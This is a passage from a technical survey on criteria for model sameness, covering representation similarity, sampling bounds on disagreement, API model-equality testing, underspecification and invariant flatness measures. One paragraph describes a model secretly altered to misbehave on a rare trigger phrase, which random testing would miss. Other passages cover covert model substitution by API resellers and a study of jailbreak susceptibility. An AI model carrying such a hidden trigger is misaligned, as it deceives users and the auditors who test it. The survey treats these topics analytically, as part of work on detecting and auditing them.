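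d²_logit = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

averaged over inputs. Every label now counts equally, however improbable it is. The paper proves that the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

1 − d²_logit / (Mμ),

where μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the logits' covariance matrix, and must be positive. If the logits hardly vary in one of the M directions, μ is small and even close logits guarantee little. The 2025 paper had proved a similar guarantee for a distance based on the variance of log-probability differences. That bound becomes uninformative once the distance reaches 1/(2M), and the trained image classifiers were not close enough for it to apply.

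KL divergence can also provide a guarantee if probabilities stay away from zero. If both models give every label a probability of at least some floor τ, then

2·KL ≤ d²_logit ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ)·KL.

With a floor of 0.001, the factor on the right is about 190,000. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved much. If only one model has such a floor, a similar but weaker bound holds.

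This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The usual method minimizes KL divergence. In the 2026 experiments, students trained instead to match logits had representations closer to a linear map of the teacher's, and probes recovered the teacher's concepts from them more successfully. The theorems cover only the last hidden layer, so two models with nearly identical logits may still differ in earlier layers.

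### Recurrent networks trained on the same task

The criteria can even move in opposite directions when researchers change the training task. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks to study how much solutions to the same task vary. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state as it goes:

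h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b).

The standard network had 128 hidden units. In each of 68 conditions, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random weights. They used four tasks:

- In the flip-flop task, the network remembers the last nonzero signal on each of several channels.
- In delayed discrimination, it compares two pulses separated by a delay.
- In sine wave generation, it produces a wave of a requested frequency.
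- In path integration, it tracks a position from speed and direction.

Training continued until the mean squared error reached a threshold (0.001 for flip-flop, 0.01 for delayed discrimination and 0.05 for the other two), then for three more passes through the training schedule. By then the average error was below 2% of its initial value on every task. The networks in each group therefore had similar losses, and the question was how much else they shared.

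Huang and colleagues measured variation between networks at three levels, including behavior and weights. For behavior, they doubled the length of the trials, or the delay in the discrimination task, and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' losses. For weights, they used the distance between recurrent matrices after reordering the hidden units to make that distance as small as possible, min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over permutation matrices P.

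The researchers used Dynamical Similarity Analysis to compare dynamics, meaning how the hidden state changes over time. It combines each hidden state with earlier ones, then fits a matrix A that predicts the next combined state. The distance between two networks is min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over orthogonal matrices C, so rotating the state space doesn't change it. To estimate the noise floor, the researchers compared two halves of the same network's activity. The 95% intervals for these distances lay between 0.006 and 0.102, and the distances averaged about a tenth of those between separately trained networks.

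The researchers made the tasks harder by adding channels, for example from 3 to 32 in the flip-flop task. They also varied network width, penalties that favor simpler weight matrices, and the strength of feature learning, which is how much training changes a network's internal features rather than reusing the random ones it started with.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Spread of losses on longer trials |
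|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | larger |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike | smaller |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | more alike | more alike | smaller |

Making delayed discrimination harder by lengthening the delay, or by requiring the network to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign, had the same effects as adding channels. The opposite trends in dynamics and weights also appeared in a different recurrent architecture trained on sine waves, and in networks trained to predict a chaotic system.

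The result for dynamics supports Cao and Yamins's "contravariance principle", which holds that harder tasks leave fewer ways to solve them. Huang and colleagues suggest that weights became less alike because harder tasks move them further from their random starting points, and so further from each other. Measurements of the weight changes during training support this. When the researchers increased feature learning directly, dynamics again became more alike and weights less alike. But the losses on longer trials became more spread out, possibly because the networks overfitted, so feature learning can't explain why harder tasks made behavior more consistent.

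The behavioral measure compares losses, not outputs. Two networks can have the same error on a longer trial but make different mistakes, so a smaller spread in error doesn't prove that they gave more similar answers.

The weight measure corrects for reordering but not for the sign changes that tanh units also allow. It also grows with the size of the weights, so part of its increase on harder tasks may reflect larger weights rather than different solutions. To compare networks of different widths, the researchers divided the distance by the number of entries in the matrix. With this correction, even unrelated random matrices get closer as they grow, which may account for some of the effect of width.

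Huang and colleagues also used SVCCA, a version of CCA that first removes directions with little variation, to compare the networks' hidden activations. The activations did not consistently become more or less alike as the task, feature learning, width or penalties changed. SVCCA ignores the order of the hidden states, so it can miss similarities in how the networks get from one state to the next.

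## On which inputs must two networks agree?

Disagreement rates, KL divergences and representation scores all depend on which inputs we choose. Two networks can look identical on one set of inputs and very different on another. For example, ReLU(x) and |x| are equal when x is positive but differ when x is negative. Nobody can test a large network on every input, so a claim that two models behave alike usually rests on a sample. Researchers disagree about how much a sample can show.

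### Is model identity a convention?

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that "the same model" has no definite meaning until someone states a criterion. Glukhov starts with behavior, noting that any finite set of tests covers only part of the input space, so two networks can agree on every test and still compute different functions. A single disagreement is enough to prove that the functions differ.

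Internal structure doesn't single out a network either, according to Glukhov. Many sets of weights compute the same function because of symmetries such as reordering neurons, and none of these sets is privileged. Anyone who compares networks by structure therefore has to choose which differences in the weights to ignore. Training records don't settle the matter, because someone still has to decide which changes to the training process produce a new model and which only update the old one.

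The choice can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system", and a compressed copy may count as the same system by its behavior but not by its weights. Glukhov would keep such requirements, but he asks people who compare models to state which notion of sameness they use and, if it concerns behavior, which inputs and what tolerance.

The argument about structure is weaker than the one about behavior, because two networks with different weights can still compute the same function. But if they have the same architecture and equal weights, they must compute the same function. A regulator who has both weight files can therefore sometimes establish that the functions are equal when testing can't. Comparing the files doesn't help if the weights are secret or if someone has compressed the copy.

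Glukhov also contrasts neural networks with conventional software, which he describes as fully testable in principle. This contrast seems overstated, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, and engineers still replace one program with another after a limited number of tests.

One reply to Glukhov is that two models are the same for practical purposes if their outputs match within an acceptable tolerance. He answers that tests can't establish such a match beyond the inputs tested, and he describes a modified model that passes every test but behaves differently on one particular input. Even if he is right, most users don't need agreement on every input. A company that replaces the model that sorts its customers' emails needs the old and new models to agree on nearly all the emails it will receive. The claim that they do specifies a distribution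 and a tolerance, as Glukhov asks, and a random sample can support it.

### What 10,000 matching answers show

Suppose two classifiers choose the same class for all of 10,000 inputs, drawn independently from some distribution. If their true disagreement rate on that distribution is d, the probability of this result is (1 − d)^10,000. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for d gives

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

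If two networks give matching answers on 10,000 randomly sampled inputs, we can be 95% confident that their true rate of disagreement is at most about 0.03%. If the rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no disagreement. In general, n matching answers give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million matching answers. A single disagreement among the 10,000 inputs would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

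This calculation supports the reply, because the bound doesn't depend on the size of the networks or the number of possible inputs. But it assumes the sample is fair. Ten thousand variations on a few hundred inputs would give a much weaker bound, and so would inputs on which someone had already tuned one model to match the other.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. If no input is more than ten times as common in a new distribution as in the old one, the disagreement rate can grow at most tenfold, to 0.3%. If the new distribution contains inputs that never occurred in the old one, the sample gives no bound.

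Random testing can miss a modification like Glukhov's even on the original distribution. Suppose someone has altered a model to misbehave whenever an input contains a certain phrase, which occurs naturally in one input in a billion. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the phrase, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time. A stated distribution and tolerance are enough for the company with the emails if future emails resemble the sample, but not if an adversary can choose the inputs.

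### Testing a served model from samples alone

Many people use language models through an online service, or API, and can't see the weights. The provider may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) without telling its users. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a way to test whether a service's answers come from the same distribution as those of the published weights. Counting disagreements wouldn't work, because language models usually generate text by random sampling, so two identical models can answer the same prompt differently.

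The user first chooses a distribution of prompts, then collects answers from both the API and a reference copy of the model. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and measures their similarity by the number of positions at which they have the same token. It then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2·S(reference, API),

where S is the average similarity of two answers, one from each of the named sources. If the two distributions are equal, the MMD is zero apart from sampling noise. To find out how large the noise can be, the researchers repeatedly drew both samples from the reference model and recalculated the estimate.

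The simulations used Wikipedia prompts in five languages, with 25 prompts per test and an average of ten answers per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which changes the weights only slightly. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia text.

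Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 endpoints, even though they accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful. Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

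An endpoint could pass with some prompts and fail with others. Amazon's Llama-3 8B passed with Wikipedia text and programming tasks but failed with chat instructions. Fireworks AI's Llama-3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia text but failed with programming tasks and chat instructions.

A pass is weak evidence that two models are the same, partly because the test misses many real differences in small samples. The similarity measure also can't detect some differences at any sample size. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and another answers AB or BA with equal probability. The models never give the same answer. But an answer from one always matches an answer from the other at exactly one position, and two answers from the same model also match at one position on average, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate all distributions,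 but chose it because it worked best with few samples.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried the same test on endpoints they had set up themselves, some of which secretly served a different model. The test missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest cases. They also audited three unofficial services that resell access to proprietary models. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the test found no significant difference between Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash and any of the three resold versions. But on medical exam questions, the official version scored 83.8% and the resold versions averaged about 37%. The researchers couldn't determine the cause.

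The test assumes that the two distributions are equal and looks for evidence against that. To show that two models are close, one needs to assume instead that they differ by more than a stated tolerance, and check whether the data rule this out. The 0.03% bound does this for classifiers.

### Equal scores, different behavior on new inputs

Models that agree on tested inputs can differ on untested ones even when nobody has tampered with them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time.

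McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences that a shallow strategy would get wrong. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both sentences contain the same words. The models' accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0% to 66%. Their scores on the standard test hadn't shown which models relied on shared words.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average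 accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Pairs of these classifiers disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of this increase is expected, because the classifiers were right on only 26% of ObjectNet images. But the range-corrected disagreement rate, which adjusts for accuracy, also rises from 0.33 on ImageNet to 0.51 on ObjectNet.

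Recent language models also vary between runs, but how much depends on what one measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three versions of a 35-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with different seeds, all reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but their accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The least accurate version omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

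The differences were smaller in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), which fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three seeds. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a mathematics test and up to 1.6 points on other benchmarks. But models with similar scores can still give different answers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small language models prompt by prompt and found that a model's particular pretraining run affected which harmful requests it refused much more than its pretraining data did.

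The best evidence for stability comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained language models with six optimizers, using the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. After 2,000 training steps, the difference in loss between the model trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, and any one of the others was nearly the same on every batch of held-out text. Two such models with the same average loss therefore have nearly the same loss on each batch. The pattern held under moderate changes to the architecture and the held-out text, but could break when the models' training data came from different sources.

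An average over the many tokens in each batch can hide differences on individual tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues found that small language models trained with different seeds made similar predictions for frequent words and for function words, such as "the", but agreed less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, the models' predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Rare words have little weight in an average over ordinary text, so two models can seem close even if they differ on the names and technical terms that matter to a particular user.

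### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Networks can agree on the data and differ elsewhere because the data don't vary in every direction. Suppose a unit receives two inputs that are always equal in the dataset. The incoming weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) then all give the same weighted sum, which is twice the shared value. On the input (1, 0), where the two values differ, the sums are 1, 2 and 5.

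Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study these data-dependent symmetries. They assume that a layer's input vectors, which have d entries, always lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Let the columns of U be k perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace. On the data, the output of a unit with incoming weights w depends only on Uᵀw, a list of k numbers, so changing w along any of the d − k directions perpendicular to the subspace has no effect. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, each unit has 950 such directions.

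These symmetries can survive in architectures built to have none. Some researchers remove the reordering symmetry of a layer's hidden units by replacing the trainable weight matrix W with

F + D ⊙ W,

where F contains fixed weights, D scales or blocks individual trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F and D are part of the architecture and stay the same in every training run. If each unit has its own pattern of fixed or blocked weights, swapping two units generally changes the function on some inputs. But Bürgin and colleagues show that the units may still be interchangeable on the data.

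One of their examples has two units and four inputs of the form (s, εs, t, εt), where s and t vary freely and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. There are no fixed weights, but D blocks half of the connections. Unit 1 receives only the first and fourth inputs, and unit 2 receives only the second and third. With activation function η, they compute

- unit 1: η(w₁s + w₄εt)
- unit 2: η(w₂εs + w₃t).

If ε isn't zero, either unit can compute η(αs + βt) for any α and β, so the two units can represent exactly the same functions on the data even though they share no inputs.

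However, the units may need weights of very different sizes. Bürgin and colleagues define a function's realization cost as the smallest norm of the trainable weights that lets a unit compute the function on the data.

| Function on the data | Cost for unit 1 | Cost for unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| η(s) | 1 | 1/ε |
| η(t) | 1/ε | 1 |

If ε is 0.1, unit 1 can compute ReLU(s) with w₁ = 1, but unit 2 needs w₂ = 10. With these weights, the two units give the same output on every input of the assumed form. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), which doesn't have that form, unit 1 outputs 1 and unit 2 outputs 0.

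The size of the weights each unit needs also affects which unit learns which feature. Two training runs of an ordinary network often learn similar features but put them in different units. Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable if independent runs consistently assign the same features to the same neurons. Suppose the layer in the example has to learn both η(s) and η(t). With ε = 0.1, the squared weights add up to 2 if unit 1 learns η(s) and unit 2 learns η(t), but to 200 if they swap features. Training that favors small weights should therefore produce the first arrangement every time. With ε = 1, the sum is 2 for both arrangements, so the result can depend on the random starting weights. The architecture is the same in both cases, so whether the neurons are identifiable depends on the data.

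To test this dependence, the researchers trained networks with 64 hidden units on artificial data and estimated how much the squared norm of the weights would grow if two units swapped roles. When all the fixed weights were zero, many swaps would have barely increased the norm, and some would have reduced it. When the fixed weights were large, nearly all swaps would have increased the norm substantially if the data varied in 32 dimensions, but many would have increased it only slightly if the data varied in two. The fixed weights bias each unit toward a particular function, which corresponds to a point in a space with as many dimensions as the data. In two dimensions, 64 random points are crowded together, so many units are biased toward similar functions and can swap roles with little effect on the norm.

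Bürgin and colleagues found that the fixed weights had a similar effect in image classifiers. They paired the units of two separately trained networks by how strongly their activations correlated. When the fixed weights were large enough, pairing each unit with the one in the same position worked almost as well as the best reordering.

Real data rarely lie exactly in a subspace, though the researchers report qualitatively similar results when they relax this assumption. Using large fixed weights to make neurons identifiable also restricts the features that a network can learn with trainable weights of a given size. The researchers proved that a two-layer ReLU network whose fixed weights dominate can't approximate certain functions well.

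## How the choice changes what counts as a flat minimum

Researchers have long suspected that a network does better on new inputs at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, than at a sharp one. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the idea to 1990s work on description length. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, we can round the weights coarsely and write the network down in fewer bits, and a network with a short description should be less prone to overfitting. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) cites an influential 2017 study by Keskar and colleagues, who found that training on small batches led to flatter minima than training on large ones. A popular training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), builds on the same idea.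 At each step it moves the weights a short distance to a point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

Whether a minimum counts as flat depends on how we measure a move away from it. The one-unit network computes the same function at (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), but the same small step in the weights can change its output far more at (10, 0.1).

### The rescaling objection

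Dinh and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most notions of flatness can't explain why deep networks generalize. They used the symmetries of ReLU networks to move a network to much sharper weights without changing its function. They also pointed out that describing the same weights in different coordinates can change their sharpness.

Most measures of sharpness use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss in perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. Suppose the one-unit network has a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(aw − 1)². At any minimum, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix from the earlier example, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is a² + w². The trace and the largest eigenvalue are therefore both 2 at (1, 1) and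 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

Measuring the loss directly also gives different results for the same function. The highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.011 around (1, 1) and 0.50 around (10, 0.1). At (1000, 0.001), the function is still the same, but the trace is about a million. Every nonzero function this network can compute therefore has versions as sharp as we like, and all versions of the same function generalize equally well.

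In this example, rescaling can't make the trace arbitrarily small, because a² + w² is always at least 2aw, which is 2 at the minimum. This contradicts Ahmed and colleagues' statement that rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large or small.

The objection refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalize badly. It doesn't rule out a correlation among the networks that training produces, because training may rarely reach lopsided weights such as (1000, 0.001). Raw sharpness also matters for training. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue is at most 2. The highest stable learning rate is therefore 1 at (1, 1) but about 0.02 at (10, 0.1), so the two points differ in whether training can stop there. A measure meant to predict performance on new inputs should still give both points the same value, because the two networks perform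 identically on those inputs.

### Measuring steps relative to the weights

One reply is to measure each step relative to the size of the weights. Increasing each weight by 10% raises the output by 21% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, apply this idea to one layer at a time. If the layer's weight matrix has rows w₁, w₂ and so on, relative flatness is

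κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) · tr(H_st),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows and H_st contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows s and t. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. In the one-unit network, the output layer has the single weight a, and the second derivative with respect to it is w². This gives κ = a²w² = 1 at every minimum.

The measure also comes with an explanation of why flatness might matter. Let φ be the features that the layer receives, meaning the activations of the layer before it, and W its weight matrix. For any matrix A,

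W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ,

so changing the features in proportion to their size has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to theirs. If the loss is insensitive to such changes in the weights, the network also tolerates small shifts in the features of its training examples. Petzka and colleagues show that random shifts of relative size δ raise the loss by about δ²κ/(2m) on average, where m is the number of features.

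This helps with new inputs only if their features resemble slightly shifted features of training examples and their labels match those of the examples they resemble. Petzka and colleagues tested the condition on labels with artificial data, using 100 datasets of 500 examples for each degree of separation between the classes. As the separation grew, κ correlated more strongly with the generalization gap, which is the difference between the loss on new data and on training data. The correlation disappeared when nearby points often had different labels. They also trained a small image classifier, LeNet5, to 110 different minima, and κ correlated with the gap more strongly than the trace of the Hessian and three other measures did.

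Relative flatness doesn't change when we scale whole layers, but it can change when we scale a single hidden unit. For example, if the absolute-value network has two training inputs, 1 and −1, both with target 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error, then κ is 2 for the output layer. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises κ to 51. Petzka and colleagues fix this by first rescaling each feature according to its spread over the data.

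Even a measure that is unchanged by every rescaling can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, if two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), outgoing weights of (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (5, −3) all give 2·ReLU(x). With a single training example, x = 1 with target 2, κ for the output layer is 4, 5 and 68 respectively. So Dinh and colleagues' objection still applies wherever a network has redundancy that the measure doesn't account for.

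The Fisher–Rao norm avoids this problem in simple ReLU networks. The norm is θᵀFθ, where θ is the weight vector and F is the Fisher matrix, which gives the KL divergence caused by a small change of weights. (Some authors take the square root.) If a ReLU network has k layers of weights and no biases, increasing every weight by a small fraction ε increases the output by a fraction of about kε. With squared error, the norm is therefore k² times the average squared output. It is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and 16 for all three versions of 2·ReLU(x).

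In this case, we can't learn anything about the loss landscape from the norm that we couldn't learn from the outputs. The claim that flat minima generalize then becomes the claim that functions with small outputs generalize. In Petzka and colleagues' LeNet5 experiment, the Fisher–Rao norm correlated more weakly with the generalization gap than any other measure they compared.

### Flatness on the quotient space

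Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, removes the symmetries by measuring flatness on the quotient space. Miyagawa puts a metric, a rule for measuring lengths, on this space and defines quotient flatness Φ as the trace of the Hessian there. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the network fits every training example exactly, Φ is the average squared length of gᵢ, the gradient of the output on example i.

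Miyagawa then proves that stable training implies a limit on Φ. Suppose each training step uses a batch of B random examples and a learning rate η. Near the minimum, a step multiplies a small displacement by I − ηA, where A is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the batch. The minimum is stable in Miyagawa's sense if no displacement grows in expected squared length. Adding this condition over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

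2·E[tr A] ≥ η·E[tr A²].

The average of tr A is Φ. Written out, tr A² is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each pair of examples in the batch. If we keep only the terms that pair an example with itself, we find that the average of tr A² is at least Φ²/B. Therefore

Φ ≤ 2B/η.

A high learning rate or a small batch thus rules out sharp minima, which fits the finding that small batches lead to flatter ones.

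However, the theorem describes training steps taken on the quotient space, but people train on the weights. For the one-unit network, suppose we measure ordinary distance in the quotient coordinate p = aw. Steps on this quotient are stable for any learning rate up to 2, whereas ordinary gradient descent at (10, 0.1) is stable only up to about 0.02. No metric on the quotient can reproduce ordinary gradient descent, because how fast p changes depends on a² + w², which differs between weights that the quotient treats as one point.

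Inferring generalization from flatness requires further assumptions. Most new inputs must lie close to a training input, without clustering around only a few of them. The network must be linear, up to a constant, near each training input, and the true function must not change too quickly. Under these conditions, a small Φ limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, and so limits the error on new inputs near the training inputs. Miyagawa concedes that the first assumption is restrictive when high-dimensional data are spread out.

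The experiments are small. Miyagawa trained a ReLU network with ten hidden units on 25 examples and checked 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. All eleven stable combinations satisfied the bound, as the theorem requires. In a second test, 28 of 32 networks reached a near-perfect fit, and all had errors well below the predicted limit. But Miyagawa drew the test inputs from small balls around the training inputs, so that the assumption about new inputs held exactly. These tests check the mathematics, but not whether flatter networks do better on real data, and Miyagawa says that the evidence for deep networks is still missing. The theory also doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

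### The quotient still needs a metric

Moving to the quotient space answers Dinh and colleagues' point about symmetries but not their point about coordinates. In the one-unit network, the product p = aw identifies each point of the quotient, and so does p³ or, for positive p, √p. The curvature at a minimum depends on which of these we treat as the ordinary measure of distance. To find it, we multiply the curvature in p by the squared rate at which p changes with the new coordinate. Suppose one network has learned the target 1 and another the target 2, each with half the squared error as its loss:

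| Coordinate | Curvature for target 1 | Curvature for target 2 | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | tie |
| p³ | 1/9 | 1/144 | target 2 |
| √p | 4 | 8 | target 1 |

So even after we remove all the symmetries, we can put the two networks in either order.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) offers a way to make sharpness independent of coordinates. The paper points out that computing a Hessian's trace already assumes a metric, usually Euclidean distance, and that sharpness changes with the coordinates only if we don't convert this metric too. For example, suppose we measure distance by changes in p. Near p = 1, a small step of s in p³ changes p by about s/3, so the curvature of 1/9 per squared unit of p³ becomes 1 per squared unit of distance, as before.

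This correctly describes how to change coordinates, but it doesn't settle which metric to start with. Someone who begins with Euclidean distance in p³ and converts it properly will get 1/9 in every coordinate system. Converting the metric properly also doesn't make (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) equally sharp, because under Euclidean distance in the weights they are different points with different curvatures. The authors present their solution as a complement to work on symmetries.

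The choice is harder for transformers. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites an argument that transformers have richer symmetries than rescaling and need a quotient construction for sharpness to be meaningful. For instance, the invertible maps in attention heads can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix the coordinates, so scaling each layer or unit to a standard size doesn't remove the ambiguity in sharpness.

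One natural metric is the change in the network's outputs. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* uses the outputs on the training sample to define distance on the quotient. The paper carries out this construction explicitly for networks whose hidden units square their inputs, which is possible because the whole function depends on a single symmetric matrix. Its experiments confirmed that ordinary flatness depends on which weights represent the function. But a metric based on outputs can ignore more changes to the weights than those due to symmetry.

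### When every minimum is equally sharp

The Fisher matrix F turns differences in outputs into a metric on the weights. Suppose we measure sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a Fisher ball, the set of small steps δ for which δᵀFδ ≤ r². At a minimum, the loss rises by ½δᵀHδ to second order, where H is the Hessian. If H equals F, then

½δᵀHδ = ½δᵀFδ ≤ ½r²,

and steps on the boundary of the ball reach this limit. The worst rise is ½r² for every network, whatever its weights, its architecture or its accuracy on new data.

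For half the squared error, H equals F on the training inputs whenever the network fits all its training targets exactly, even if it has memorized random targets. For cross-entropy, H equals F if each label occurs exactly as often as the network predicts.

In the one-unit network with r = 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.005 around both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The step needed for this rise is longer at (1, 1) in ordinary distance, but both steps have the same length in the Fisher metric. Because the measure is invariant, it can't rank networks that fit their data.

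Ahmed and colleagues use a closely related measure, tr(F⁻¹H), and prove that it doesn't depend on the coordinates. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum, changing coordinates replaces F with (J⁻¹)ᵀFJ⁻¹ and H with (J⁻¹)ᵀHJ⁻¹, and the factors cancel in the trace. But if H equals F, F⁻¹H is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of parameters. The measure also requires F to be invertible, which it isn't in a network with a rescaling symmetry, because moving the weights in some directions leaves the outputs unchanged.

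In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues avoided the second problem by using only the diagonal entries of the two matrices and adding a small constant λ to those of F:

Σ Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + λ).

They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. With λ = 0.01, it gives 1.98 for the one-unit network at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1), so (10, 0.1) now looks flatter despite its larger trace. They report that the measure tracked generalization in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, while the ordinary trace did not. This success could come partly from real differences between H and F and partly from the approximation.

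### Do invariant measures predict generalization?

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) tested whether better networks are flatter under measures unaffected by rescaling whole layers. They trained image classifiers with and without three common forms of regularization (methods intended to reduce overfitting): SAM, weight decay, and data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Each condition had ten runs, and matching runs in different conditions had the same initial weights and data order.

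The table shows averages for ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalization gap.

| Training | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75 |
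| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The sharpest networks performed best and the flattest worst. The regularized networks were usually also better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in other architectures, though with exceptions. On the 200-class dataset TinyImageNet, SAM slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm but still raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

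Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that the task may require this complexity. To test this, they trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles. All the networks classified every training and test point correctly, but sharpness increased as the circles moved closer together. A tight boundary between classes can therefore produce a sharp minimum without overfitting.

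Confidence may also explain the table. With cross-entropy, the curvature nearly vanishes once a network gives the right answers probabilities close to 1. For example, a classifier with two classes and a single output weight has a κ of 0.42 when its score for the correct class leads by 2. If we multiply the weight by 5, the lead grows to 10 and κ falls to 0.0045, although the classifier still chooses the same class. The two classifiers are the same model by the criterion of equal predictions, but one is about 90 times flatter than the other.

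The unregularized networks in the table had the most opportunity to become overconfident, because they could fit every training image perfectly. Their calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 0.186, compared with 0.014 for augmentation and SAM combined. The networks trained with augmentation hadn't fully fitted their training data, so they would have had more curvature even without a more complex function. SAM alone gives a fairer comparison because training accuracy was 100% with and without it, although networks with equal accuracy can still differ in confidence. Adding SAM alone roughly doubled κ and raised test accuracy by 7 points.

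A further experiment, with partly random training labels, has a similar difficulty. As the share of random labels rose from 0% to 100%, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283, while κ rose only from 34 to 47. Both were calculated on the original images with their correct labels. The norm uses the gradient of the loss on those labels, so it responds strongly when a network gives wrong answers. κ uses the final layer's Hessian, which doesn't depend on the labels. Most of the increase in the norm may therefore reflect errors on the correctly labeled data.

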